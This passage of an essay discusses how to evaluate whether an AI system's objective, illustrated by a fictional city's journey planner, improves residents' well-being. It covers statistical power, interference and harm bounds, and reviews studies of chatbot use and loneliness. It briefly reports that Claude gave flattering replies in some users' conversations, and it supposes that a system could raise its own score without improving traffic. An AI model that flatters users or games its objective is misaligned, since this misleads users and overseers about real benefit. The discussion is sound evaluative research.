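where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The figure 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, which raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80 per cent power, meaning that the survey detects a real change of size d four times out of five. With σ = 2 and d = 0.02, n is about 157,000, or more than half the adults in the city, in each survey.

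A panel needs fewer people because much of the variation between them cancels out when the council subtracts each person's first answer from the second. If the two answers correlate at r, the formula becomes

n = 2σ²(1 − r)(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

At r = 0.6, the panel needs about 63,000 people, all of whom have to answer twice.

Most of the difficulty comes from the 80 per cent of residents who don't use the planner. They dilute the effect to a fifth of its size, and because the formula divides by the square of d, the survey needs 25 times as many people. A lottery among willing users avoids this:

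| Comparison | Difference to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent surveys of the city | 0.02 | 157,000 in each |
| One panel of the city, with answers correlated at 0.6 | 0.02 | 63,000, surveyed twice |
| Lottery for access, if every winner uses the planner | 0.1 | 6,300 in each group |
| The same lottery, adjusting for scores before the launch | 0.1 | 4,000 in each group |
| Two versions of the planner, with effects of 0.10 and 0.08 on users | 0.02 | 157,000 in each group |

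An effect of 0.1 points is 0.05 standard deviations here, close to what the 2020 experiment found for quitting Facebook, so the example isn't too pessimistic. The last row shows why an objective is hard to validate. Two sensible objectives will often have similar effects, so choosing between them can take far more people than showing that the system has an effect. Harnwick couldn't run a trial that large, though a platform with a hundred million users could.

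The first two rows are also too optimistic, because they cover only whether the average changed. To compare that change with Aldmere's, the council would need four independent surveys of about 314,000 people each, one before and one after in each city. Even then, it couldn't distinguish an effect of the planner from a local event that moved one city's average by 0.02.

With 1,000 people in each survey, a common size for an opinion poll, the council could reliably detect only a change of about 0.25, so it would learn almost nothing about an effect of 0.02 from a result of "no significant change". A significant result could mislead it. The measured change would have to be at least 0.175 to be significant, nearly nine times the true effect, and about a quarter of significant results would point in the wrong direction. A small city should use a measure closer to what the system changes, such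 as stress during journeys, or pool its results with other cities.

### When a system affects people who don't use it

In the dilution calculation, the planner had no effect on non-users. But it could save its users time by sending them through quiet streets, which would wake residents and delay other drivers.

| | Users | Non-users | City average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the planner | 7.20 | 7.20 | 7.20 |
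| 20 per cent have it | 7.25 | 7.15 | 7.17 |

The first row shows how the same two groups would have scored without the planner. A lottery would show users scoring 0.10 points higher than non-users, and the council would conclude that the planner had worked. But the city is 0.03 points worse off than it would be without the planner. One person's outcome depends on what other people receive, which statisticians call *interference*. The lottery correctly measures what one resident gains by having the planner while others' use stays the same, whereas the council wants to know what happens to everyone when the planner spreads.

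Interference is likely whenever people compete for the same thing. If an AI tool helps job applicants write better letters, its users may get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. A trial would then show a large benefit even if the number of jobs stayed the same. Other effects reach users and non-users alike, so comparing the two groups misses them. If landlords use software that raises rents across a city, tenants pay more whether or not they use AI. If employers come to expect the speed of someone working with an AI assistant, people who work without one also have to hurry.

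Felton makes the same argument about social media. Experiments in which one person quits while her friends carry on find small effects. She may still see posts that friends show her, be affected by their low moods, miss plans they make online, and attend a school that assumes everyone has an account. If they all quit together, the benefit could be much larger. The small estimates that critics cite are therefore weak evidence against the idea that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health, though they aren't evidence for it either.

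The college study can capture some of this interference, because Facebook reached whole campuses and the survey included students with and without accounts. Its estimate of 0.085 is about 40 per cent larger than the 0.060 from the 2020 experiment. Interference could explain the gap, but the studies also differ in the users' ages, the measures and the version of Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues note that their effect on severe depression, 0.07 standard deviations, is close to the 0.09 for feeling depressed in the 2018 experiment. This similarity would fit an effect that comes mostly from people's own use. So nobody yet knows how much of social media's effect the experiments miss.

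### Randomising whole communities

The most direct remedy is to assign the system by lottery to whole communities instead of individuals. Some towns get the system while others wait, and evaluators survey users and non-users in both sets of towns. If the system helps its users by harming their neighbours, the town's average includes both effects. Felton suggests that such trials could also help researchers study widespread access to generative AI.

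A more elaborate version varies the share of residents who get access. The planner might go to nobody in some towns, a random 20 per cent of residents in others and a random 80 per cent in the rest. Comparing residents with and without access in the same town shows what individuals gain from it. Comparing residents without access across towns shows how other people's use affects them.

The drawback of assigning whole towns by lottery is that the number of towns matters more than the number of people. Suppose towns' average life satisfaction differs with a standard deviation of 0.2 for reasons unrelated to the system. To detect an effect of 0.02 on the average, evaluators would need about 1,570 towns in each group, even if they surveyed every resident. If a town's average correlates at 0.9 from one year to the next, adjusting for the previous year's score reduces this to about 300. Detecting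 an effect of 0.1 on the town average would take about 63 towns in each group without that adjustment. Someone also has to persuade the towns to accept the lottery, keep the system out of half of them, and pay for surveys long enough for the effects to appear.

The remedy is only partial because a system's effects spread beyond the towns that have it. People who live in a town still waiting for the system may work in one that has it, and a company that adopts AI may cut jobs in both. Any effect that reaches every town at once cancels out of the comparison. This also happens in a staggered rollout, where the term δₜ absorbs whatever changes everywhere at the same time. If AI lowered wages across a whole country, for example, a trial comparing its towns could find no effect on well-being even though everyone was worse off.

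## What studies of AI use have found

Researchers studying AI and well-being have so far followed individual users, or workers in jobs that AI might change. They have asked whether heavy users are worse off than light users, whether people feel better after they stop using AI, and whether some kinds of use are better for people than others. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a societal objective. A council like Harnwick's can still use these studies to estimate how large an effect to expect and to see which measures respond within weeks.

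### Anthropic's survey of Claude users

The largest recent survey of this kind is *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), released on 2 December by Anthropic, which makes and sells the chatbot Claude. Anthropic's researchers surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March, had a version of Claude interview them, and compared their answers with records of how they used the product. In September, 624 of them answered again. The survey covered life satisfaction and three narrower judgements, about people's capabilities, self-knowledge and relationships.

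In March, about 70 per cent of respondents said their lives were going well or very well, according to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). Surveys of the general public give similar figures but use different questions and scales. Six months later, respondents' life satisfaction, relationships and self-knowledge had not changed significantly. Their average capability score had fallen from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24.

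The lack of change in life satisfaction is weaker evidence than it may seem. If people's answers six months apart correlate at 0.6, the smallest change a panel of 624 can reliably detect is about 0.1 standard deviations. Quitting Facebook changed people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, so this survey could easily miss an effect of that size. Everyone in the survey was also already using Claude in March, so any effect it had on their lives by then would affect both sets of answers equally.

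It isn't clear that Claude caused the fall in capability scores. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in use explained it. If anything, people who used Claude more in September than in March felt slightly more capable, although this link was no longer significant after the study's strictest correction for multiple tests. The largest drop was in agreement with a statement about gaining new skills and knowledge, according to HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες*. Many young people start a course or a job in September, and beginners often feel less capable than they did a few months earlier. A comparison group of people the same age who don't use Claude would have shown whether scores fell among non-users too.

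The interviews also cast doubt on the measure itself. A quarter of those aged 18 to 24 said one of their skills had got worse since they began using AI, compared with 7 per cent of those aged 45 and over. But people who reported losing a skill didn't rate their capabilities any lower. The researchers suspect that many people now count what they can do with AI's help as part of their own ability. If that's right, someone could forget how to write a report unaided and still give the same score, so only a test of skills would reveal the loss.

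How much people used Claude had almost no connection with their well-being. Active minutes, days of use and number of conversations were unrelated to all four scores, and even the heaviest 1 per cent of users showed no sign of being worse off. How people used AI had a stronger connection with well-being. Those who said they used it deliberately and felt in control of their use scored higher, especially on self-knowledge. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), gives a correlation of 0.36 for self-knowledge, which corresponds to about 13 per cent of the variation in those scores. This correlation doesn't show that deliberate use helps, because people who generally feel in control of life will probably answer both sets of questions favourably. Anthropic makes the same point about its results as a whole.

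Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists further limits. The participants were paid volunteers and included disproportionately many heavy users and paying subscribers. The company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. Only 28 per cent completed the second survey, and people who had cut back on Claude were more likely to drop out. This could hide harm if they had cut back because they felt worse. Nobody outside the company has reviewed the study, and Anthropic benefits commercially from the finding that heavy use is harmless. In its favour, the company also published the less flattering result about young people.

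### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Between May and July 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when people stop using AI assistants, which a survey of people who chose their own level of use can't show. The participants were 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and 84 per cent named productivity as their most frequent purpose.

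The effects below are differences between the two groups' changes from the start of the study, in standard deviations. A positive number means the score rose more, or fell less, in the two-week group.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after use resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 (p = 0.03) | −0.16 (p = 0.02) |
| Social support | +0.10 (p = 0.02) | |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 (p = 0.02) | |
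| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (p = 0.05, not significant) | |
| Emotional state | Not significant | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Broader psychological well-being | Not significant | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Feeling competent | Not significant at the end | +0.18 (p = 0.004) |
| Feeling autonomous | Not significant at the end | +0.18 (p = 0.03) |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 (not significant) | |

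People felt less lonely and saw more of others, but they were not measurably happier in general. These estimates are imprecise. The p-values imply 95 per cent ranges for loneliness of about −0.19 to −0.01 during the break and −0.30 to −0.03 afterwards, which overlap so much that the effect may not have grown. The null results are just as imprecise. For emotional state at the follow-up, the range is about −0.07 to 0.22, so the benefit could be zero or more than three times that of quitting Facebook.

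The study was also small for effects of this size, because the researchers chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3. An estimate for loneliness had to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant, so the reported 0.10 may overstate the true effect.

In the two-week group, 86 per cent of participants completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent in the one-day group. The difference may be due to the bonus for complying, which was $80 for the two-week break and $5.71 for the one-day break. Adjusting for measured differences between those who stayed and those who dropped out gave similar results, but the dropouts from the two groups could still differ in ways that nobody measured.

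Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. For example, people who had just spent two weeks without AI may have wanted to believe that going without it helped. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups' use did not differ significantly. The records cover fewer people and only one product, so they don't disprove the self-reports.

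The daily surveys give the loneliness result some support. The gap in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks, as one would expect if people gradually changed their habits. In written answers, 8 per cent of the two-week group said they had turned to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, for instance by asking relatives for recipes. But 42 per cent described little or no change in their social lives.

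Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and the US National Science Foundation helped fund the study. An OpenAI grant helped pay participants, but Zhao and colleagues say the company had no part in the design or analysis. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) still described the paper as a preprint in December.

### Why the two studies don't contradict each other

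Someone who read about both studies that week could have concluded that the amount of AI use doesn't matter and that giving up AI makes people less lonely, and these conclusions can both be true.

The two studies roughly agree where they measured similar things. Anthropic found no significant change in life satisfaction over six months, and Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. The clearest effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment was on loneliness, which Anthropic didn't score. The closest of Anthropic's four scores was for relationships, but people may find it hard to notice contact that never happened. In Anthropic's interviews, 48 per cent saw no change in their relationships and only 4 per cent said AI replaced some human contact.

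Anthropic also compared people who used Claude more with people who used it less, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared using AI assistants with stopping. In the experiment, stopping reduced loneliness, but the reduction was no larger for people who had used AI for more hours a day. An office worker who stops asking colleagues for help once she has a chatbot may lose those conversations whether she uses it for twenty minutes a day or two hours. Comparing light and heavy users like her would show no difference in loneliness, even though both might be less lonely if they stopped.

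The amount of use can also have an effect even when the correlation is zero. If heavy use worsened people's relationships by 0.1 standard deviations, but heavy users tended to have sociable jobs that improved their relationships by the same amount, a survey would find no link.

The findings on length of use are harder to reconcile. The break reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but Anthropic found almost no link between well-being and how long people had used Claude. Perhaps people who feel worse with a chatbot tend to stop using it, so a survey of long-standing users mostly reaches the people it suits. The products and participants also differed.

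The evidence that AI makes people feel less able is weak. Claude users came to feel less capable, and people in the experiment felt more competent after a break from ChatGPT. But Claude users who increased their use didn't feel less capable, and the gain in competence appeared only after people were free to use AI again. A longer trial that includes a skills test could settle the question.

### Trials that assign people to a chatbot

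Zhao and colleagues took AI away from people who were used to it. Other researchers have asked people to use a chatbot, which can have different effects from taking one away, just as the effects of joining a social network may not be the reverse of the effects of leaving it.

The best-known of these trials was part of a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. According to the MIT Media Lab, the researchers wanted to find out how people were affected by features such as the chatbot's personality, or speaking instead of typing, and by different kinds of use. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use.

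The finding that attracted most attention was that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable (Fortune, 2025). Although it comes from a randomised trial, this finding is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked for longer. In the other part of the project, OpenAI used software to analyse nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed users about how they felt. Even that much data can't establish whether the conversations affected people's feelings or their feelings affected how they used ChatGPT.

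A much larger trial gives better evidence about personal conversations. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults in which talking to a chatbot increased loneliness. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) appears to be the registered plan for the same trial. The researchers proposed to assign one group to daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days while the other carried on as usual. They also planned to record real-life interactions, which would show whether people had less contact with others or only felt lonelier.

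Smaller trials have had different results, partly because they compared the chatbot with different things:

- In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks and the other played word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. Its users did report a stronger desire to connect with others after one week and after two.
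- In a two-week trial that PsyPost describes, students who texted a random fellow student every day became less lonely. Students who texted a chatbot designed to be empathetic did not.
- In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students at several institutions had access to an AI mental-health tool for a semester. Their loneliness fell by slightly more than that of students without it, with a standardised effect of 0.03, and their sense of belonging rose by 0.04.

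In the last trial, both groups became less lonely over the semester, so the tool accounts for only part of its users' improvement.

These results don't establish that chatbots in general make people lonelier or less lonely. A chatbot may be no worse than a word game but a poor substitute for a fellow student. Likewise, an assistant that answers questions about bus times in Harnwick would have a different social effect if it replaced a helpful clerk than if it replaced a printed timetable.

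### Following users and workers for longer

The trials last from two weeks to a semester, which may be too short for life satisfaction to change. Panel studies can run longer, but they don't assign participants at random.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters. Of 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered again about a year later. Continued use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but because 63 per cent of participants dropped out, the result depends heavily on that correction. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes another year-long study, of adults in four English-speaking countries. It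 found that loneliness led people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that doing so may then have made them lonelier. If both effects are real, a survey taken at a single time would overstate the harm, because some of the users were lonely to begin with.

Surveys of chatbot users leave out other people whom AI affects. In *Artificial Intelligence and Workers' Well-Being*, Giuntella, König and Stella (2023) instead used German panel data from 2000 to 2020 to compare workers in occupations exposed to AI with other workers. They classified people by their first occupation in the data, so a worker who later left an exposed occupation still counted as exposed. Otherwise, AI could have changed who was in each group. The two groups had followed similar trends before AI became widely available.

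An earlier version of one study found that, from 2015 onwards, workers exposed to AI became less satisfied with their lives and jobs and more worried about job security. It found no significant effect on mental health, anxiety or depression. The journal version, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), reported no sizeable negative effect on well-being or mental health, and some evidence of better health, possibly because jobs had become less physically demanding. A small fall in life satisfaction would be compatible with both versions. But the same team reached a more reassuring conclusion from data on the same country and years, so the result probably depends on details of the analysis.

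The data also end two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they cover an earlier generation of AI, which employers chose for many different purposes. "Exposed" describes a person's occupation, so some exposed workers may never have used AI.

### How close the evidence comes to testing an objective

The trial by Fang and colleagues comes closest to the comparison that Harnwick needs, because every participant used ChatGPT and the researchers varied features such as its voice and personality. But they didn't vary its objective, and no version was built to advance a population's combined values.

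In Anthropic's study, Claude gave flattering replies in 8 per cent of women's conversations and 2.6 per cent of men's in the spring, according to HuffPost Greece. By September the figures had fallen to 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. If Anthropic had kept a random group of users on a more flattering version, it could have estimated how reducing flattery affected users' well-being.

Diario TI reports that Anthropic is testing a feature that lets users tell Claude how they want to interact with it and has the model remember their answer. This comes closer to building an objective from people's stated values, although each person's values would guide only their own conversations. Anthropic plans to measure whether the feature leads people to use Claude more intentionally. Since nobody has shown that intentional use improves people's lives, Anthropic would also need to measure life satisfaction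 or feelings, preferably while a randomly chosen half of users wait for the feature.

The table compares what each study can establish. "Cause" refers to whether the design can separate the effect of AI from other influences.

| Study | Cause | Duration | Population | Choice of objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, because people chose their own use | Six months | Paid volunteers who already used Claude | No comparison of objectives |
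| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, for giving up AI assistants | Two weeks, with a follow-up two weeks later | Americans who used ChatGPT daily and would stop for $40 a week | No, because stopping removes the software and its objective together |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes for assigned features, no for amount of use | Four weeks | People who agreed to use ChatGPT for a study | Compares features, but no societal objective |
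| Fréget and colleagues | Yes, for daily personal conversations | 28 days | French adults | No, because only the kind of use varies |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Yes, compared with word games | Three weeks | People willing to do a daily task | No, because it tests one chatbot |
| Trial described by PsyPost | Yes, compared with a human peer or a journal | Two weeks | Students | No, because it tests one chatbot |
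| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | Yes, for access to one tool | One semester | Students at several institutions | No, because it tests one tool |
| *Living with AI Companions* | No, because people chose their own use | About a year | Character.AI users, 37 per cent of whom returned | No comparison of objectives |
| Study described by Hedrih | No, although it can show which change came first | One year | Adults in four English-speaking countries | No comparison of objectives |
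| Giuntella and colleagues | Only if exposed and other workers would have followed parallel trends | 2000 to 2020 | German workers | No, because it combines many employers' systems |

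## What a population average says about individuals

Suppose Harnwick holds its lottery for the journey planner and every winner uses it. A year later, 70 per cent of the winners say they are satisfied with their lives, compared with 65 per cent of the people still waiting. The average effect is 5 percentage points. These figures fit equally well whether the planner made 5 per cent of people satisfied and harmed nobody, or made 35 per cent satisfied and 30 per cent dissatisfied.

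Each resident has two possible answers, one with the planner and one without it, and the council sees only one of them. If a lottery winner says she is dissatisfied, nobody can check what she would have said had she lost. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives the example of a website where 50% of users click with either the old design or the new one. The new design may have changed nobody's behavior, or it may have stopped half the users from clicking and led the other half to start.

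### Working out how many people could have lost

Everyone in the trial belongs to one of four groups. Let *a* be the percentage who would be satisfied either way, *g* the percentage whom the planner makes satisfied, *l* the percentage whom it makes dissatisfied, and *d* the percentage who would be dissatisfied either way. Because of the lottery, the two survey results apply to the same population:

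a + g = 70 (satisfied with the planner)
a + l = 65 (satisfied without it)
a + g + l + d = 100

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *g* − *l* = 5, and subtracting the first from the third gives *l* + *d* = 30. Since neither *l* nor *d* can be negative, *l* can be anywhere from 0 to 30, so *g* can be anywhere from 5 to 35.

| | Satisfied either way | Made satisfied | Made dissatisfied | Dissatisfied either way |
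|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest losers | 65% | 5% | 0% | 30% |
| The two answers are unrelated | 45.5% | 24.5% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| Most losers | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0% |

If p₁ is the share satisfied with the system and p₀ the share satisfied without it, the general rule is

max(0, p₀ − p₁) ≤ share made dissatisfied ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

These limits are known as the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997), in *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, applied such bounds to the evaluation of social programmes and found that they were not very informative on their own. In Harnwick, for example, the range is too wide to tell us much, since universal access to the planner could make anywhere from none to 6,000 of the 20,000 volunteers dissatisfied.

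A larger trial would measure the 70 and the 65 more precisely but leave the range between the bounds as wide as before. Clements, Heckman and Smith write in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments* (1994) that even an ideal experiment generally determines only a programme's mean impact, not the median impact or how the impacts are distributed. The mean impact can be determined because the average of everyone's individual changes equals the difference between the average with the programme and the average without it. Suppose three people would score 3, 5 and 7 without the planner, and 5, 7 and 3 respectively with it. The mean and median scores are the same in both cases, although two people gained and one lost.

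Replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale widens the range further, because people have more ways to move down. Suppose 30 per cent of people who have the planner are dissatisfied, compared with 35 per cent of those without it. In both groups, 40 per cent are fairly satisfied and the rest are very satisfied. Under the formulas in *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence* (Mandel and Rodan, 2026), up to 55 per cent of people could have dropped by at least one answer.

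The council could narrow the range by assuming that people who would be satisfied without the planner are at least as likely as others to be satisfied with it. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) describes this as assuming that the two possible answers are not negatively correlated. This assumption would cut the largest possible share of losers from 30 per cent to 19.5 per cent, as shown in the middle row of the table. Clements and colleagues had to assume a strong positive link to get plausible results from a social experiment that followed women's earnings and employment.

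The assumption is often reasonable for a tool that people use separately. It is much less safe for traffic lights, which may speed up one resident's journey by making another wait. If the new timings take green time from the well-served centre and give it to the northern estates, the losers will mostly be people who were satisfied before. No trial can test the assumption, because that would require both answers from the same person. The assumption also guarantees less when there are several possible answers. Mandel and Rodan found cases in which the two answers are strongly and positively linked, yet slightly more people lose than if the answers were unrelated.

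### When districts and residents point in opposite directions

A council without a lottery may have only the average score of each district and the share of residents there who use the planner. Suppose Harnwick's three districts have equal populations and these figures:

| District | Share using the planner | Users' life satisfaction | Non-users' life satisfaction | District average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
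| Northern estates | 20% | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Riverside | 40% | 6.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Centre | 60% | 7.4 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

Average life satisfaction is higher in districts where more residents use the planner. A straight line through the three averages implies that going from no users to all users would raise life satisfaction by 3 points. But in every district, users score half a point lower than non-users. Inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups is called the *ecological fallacy*, and here the inference gets even the direction of the relationship wrong. The centre is wealthier, so its residents are more satisfied and also more likely to own a recent phone.

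Surveying individuals doesn't solve the problem if the analyst ignores where they live. Across the whole city, users average 6.93 and non-users 7.04, so the half-point gap within districts shrinks to about a tenth. Even the half-point gap isn't evidence that the planner harms anyone, because people with miserable commutes may be more likely to download it. The council needs to compare users with non-users within districts to measure the gap properly, and to offer the planner by lottery to find out whether the planner causes it.

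### Comparing groups chosen in advance

Although the council can't see individual effects, it can estimate average effects for kinds of people. Suppose half the volunteers drive and half take the bus:

| Group | Satisfied with the planner | Satisfied without it | Possible share made dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 95% | 80% | 0 to 5% |
| Bus passengers | 45% | 50% | 5 to 50% |
| Everyone | 70% | 65% | 2.5 to 27.5% |

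The last entry is the average of the two above it. The range has narrowed at both ends, and the council now knows that the planner made at least some people dissatisfied, which it could not tell from the overall figures.

Kallus did this with data from a French experiment on help for unemployed people. Moving everyone from privately run to publicly run job counselling would have slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. Without information about the participants, the share of people made worse off by the change could have been zero. Once he took their characteristics into account, the lower limit on that share rose above zero, so some people who would have found work under the private scheme would have stayed unemployed under the public one. But the ranges narrowed only somewhat, and he could not identify those people.

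Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, prove that dividing people more finely never widens the true range. In practice, though, smaller groups give less reliable percentages, and each group's result is still an average. Some 18- to 24-year-olds in Anthropic's survey may have gained even though the group's average capability score fell. In later work on an education programme, Smith and his co-authors found that neither conventional methods nor machine learning could explain more than a small fraction of the variation in the programme's effects.

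The greater danger is finding differences that don't exist. If the planner affects everyone alike, 20 independent tests for differences between groups, at the 5 per cent level, have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive, as they would with 20 indicators on a dashboard. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* cites the example of ISIS-2, a medical trial whose researchers illustrated the problem by analysing their patients by star sign. Testing results repeatedly as they arrive also produces false positives. Five looks at the usual threshold raise the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to nearly 19 per cent, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials.

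People also misread subgroup results by checking each group separately. Suppose life satisfaction rises by 0.12 points among older residents and 0.05 among younger ones, each with a margin of error of 0.10. Only the first rise is statistically significant, so a newspaper might report that the planner works for older residents but not younger ones. But the two rises differ by only 0.07, with a margin of error of 0.14, so chance could easily explain the difference. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* recommends testing that difference directly, with a test of interaction. With two equal groups, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times the sample, so the planner trial that needed 6,300 people on each side would need about 25,000 on each side.

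Choosing the groups beforehand limits the number of tests but doesn't make the findings reliable. According to *Does Characterization of Phenotypic Heterogeneity Provide Mechanistic Insights*, when a heart-failure trial finds no overall effect, differences between subgroups usually fail to reappear in later trials, even if the researchers planned the comparisons. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* therefore recommends pursuing such a finding only if, besides a significant interaction, there is a plausible mechanism, an explanation of why the other group doesn't respond, and supporting results on other outcomes. Harnwick could be fairly confident about harm to residents of side streets if it had named them as a group before the launch, could show that the planner sends cars past their homes, and found that they also slept worse.

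### Switching the system on and off for one person

To come as close as it can to seeing both answers, the council can give one resident the planner for some periods and withdraw it for others, in random order (a *crossover* design). If a nurse reports how stressful her journeys are in each period, the council can subtract her average stress with the planner from her average without it.

Her stress also varies for reasons unrelated to the planner, and one person provides only a few periods of data. Suppose her fortnightly average varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. After four fortnights with the planner and four without, the margin of error on its effect on her is about 0.7 points. Reducing that to 0.2 would take 48 fortnights of each, or nearly four years, and by then she may have changed jobs. Shorter periods would allow more comparisons, but she may remember the planner's routes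 after losing it, and the periods without it would then no longer show what her journeys would be like if she had never had it.

Like swapping objectives between districts, this works for tension behind the wheel but not for life satisfaction. It is also useless for irreversible losses, such as a shop that closed when the traffic moved elsewhere. It misses interference too, because lorries will keep passing her window while other people use the planner.

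### Asking the people affected

The council can also ask residents directly how the system has affected them. A man who writes that cars have queued outside his bedroom since March may belong to a group that nobody thought to list, and he can explain how the harm happens, which a well-being score doesn't show. If traffic records confirm the queue and his diary records broken sleep starting the same week, the council has good evidence of how the system has affected him, regardless of the average.

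The man who wrote to complain may still be wrong about the cause, and people who distrust AI may be more likely to complain. Others will never know they were harmed, such as a job applicant whose form was rejected by a screening program before any person saw it. Complaints are therefore a poor way to count the people harmed, but they are more useful for deciding what to test. The council can use the man's letter to define a subgroup for the next trial, then check on new data whether that subgroup is harmed.

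### Justifying the result to someone it harms

Suppose this work shows that the planner raised the city's average well-being and that a night-shift nurse who doesn't use it now sleeps four hours a day instead of seven. Is the council justified in keeping the planner?

An aggregationist, who holds that gains to some people can outweigh losses to others, would say yes if the gains are large enough. The council could tell the nurse that it gave her sleep the same weight as anyone else's, and that removing the planner would harm other people more in total than it would help her. This is a real justification, because on this view she matters as much as they do. Critics reply that she does not receive the other residents' gains, so a larger total does not compensate her.

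For an aggregationist, the uncertainty about who gained and who lost matters little. Seventy per cent of people are satisfied in every row of the first table, whether 30 per cent lost or nobody did. Any rule that depends only on the final scores and not on whose they are, including an inequality-averse total, must rate the three rows as equally good. An aggregationist still doesn't know the size of the changes, because the table records only "satisfied" or "dissatisfied", and would ask for full scores, how long the effects last, and the effects on people who don't use the planner.

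The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a different answer in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On his view, contractualism, an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it could reasonably be rejected by someone. Each objection has to come from an individual's own standpoint, so many people's small complaints can't be added together to make a large one. In his best-known example, a technician is trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon holds that they must free him at once, however many people are watching.

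This doesn't mean that everyone who loses out can reasonably reject a principle. A pedestrian who waits ten seconds longer so that ambulances get through has a weaker complaint than a patient who would otherwise arrive too late. The nurse has a stronger case. She loses three hours of sleep a day, while each driver would lose two minutes if the planner avoided her street, so she could reasonably reject a principle that allows sending traffic down it.

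Contractualism has its own difficulty with numbers. If the only alternative deprived 10,000 people of two and a half hours of sleep each, comparing complaints one at a time would still favour the nurse, which is hard to accept. Scanlon allowed the number of people affected to decide between equally serious harms, but critics doubt that this goes far enough. Contractualists also disagree about risk. New traffic lights in a large city may eventually contribute to somebody's death, and if that person's complaint counts in full, the council could hardly change anything. Some contractualists therefore weigh each person's complaint by how likely the harm was beforehand. Others object that this makes it too easy to impose a terrible loss on someone, as long as nobody knows in advance who it will be.

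A contractualist would ask the council for information that the average leaves out: what the worst losses are, whether the same people bear several of them, and how much the best alternative would burden each of the others. The council needn't identify everyone who loses, because Scanlon's test considers the reasons that anyone in a given position would have, such as someone who sleeps by day beside a busy road. If complaints depend on the chance of harm beforehand, the council needs to know the risk for people in each position. The bounds are a serious obstacle to this, because a bus passenger's chance of being made dissatisfied could be 5 per cent or 50. If complaints depend on what actually happened, the council needs evidence about particular people, so it has to read the letters and visit the street at night.

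## Using the result to revise the objective

Harnwick's engineer reported that the system's score rose by 12 per cent. Suppose evaluators then compare the city with Aldmere, survey enough people to detect any worthwhile gain in life satisfaction, and find none. Aliman and Kester want a society to update its ethical goal function regularly, so the council has to decide whether this result is a reason to change the weights.

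### What a mismatch shows

The weights are only one possible culprit. Perhaps the objective rewards things that matter little to residents' lives, but perhaps the software raised its score without improving the traffic. Residents may have benefited in ways that a question about life as a whole doesn't pick up. Aldmere may have had an unusually good year, or a year may be too short for calmer journeys to affect how people judge their lives. Four checks are enough to tell any two of these explanations apart:

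| Where the fault lies | Observers at junctions | Other comparison cities | Diaries of journeys and sleep | Same survey a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Traffic improved as scored | Still no gain | No gain | No gain |
| System's pursuit of it | Traffic did not improve as scored | Still no gain | No gain | No gain |
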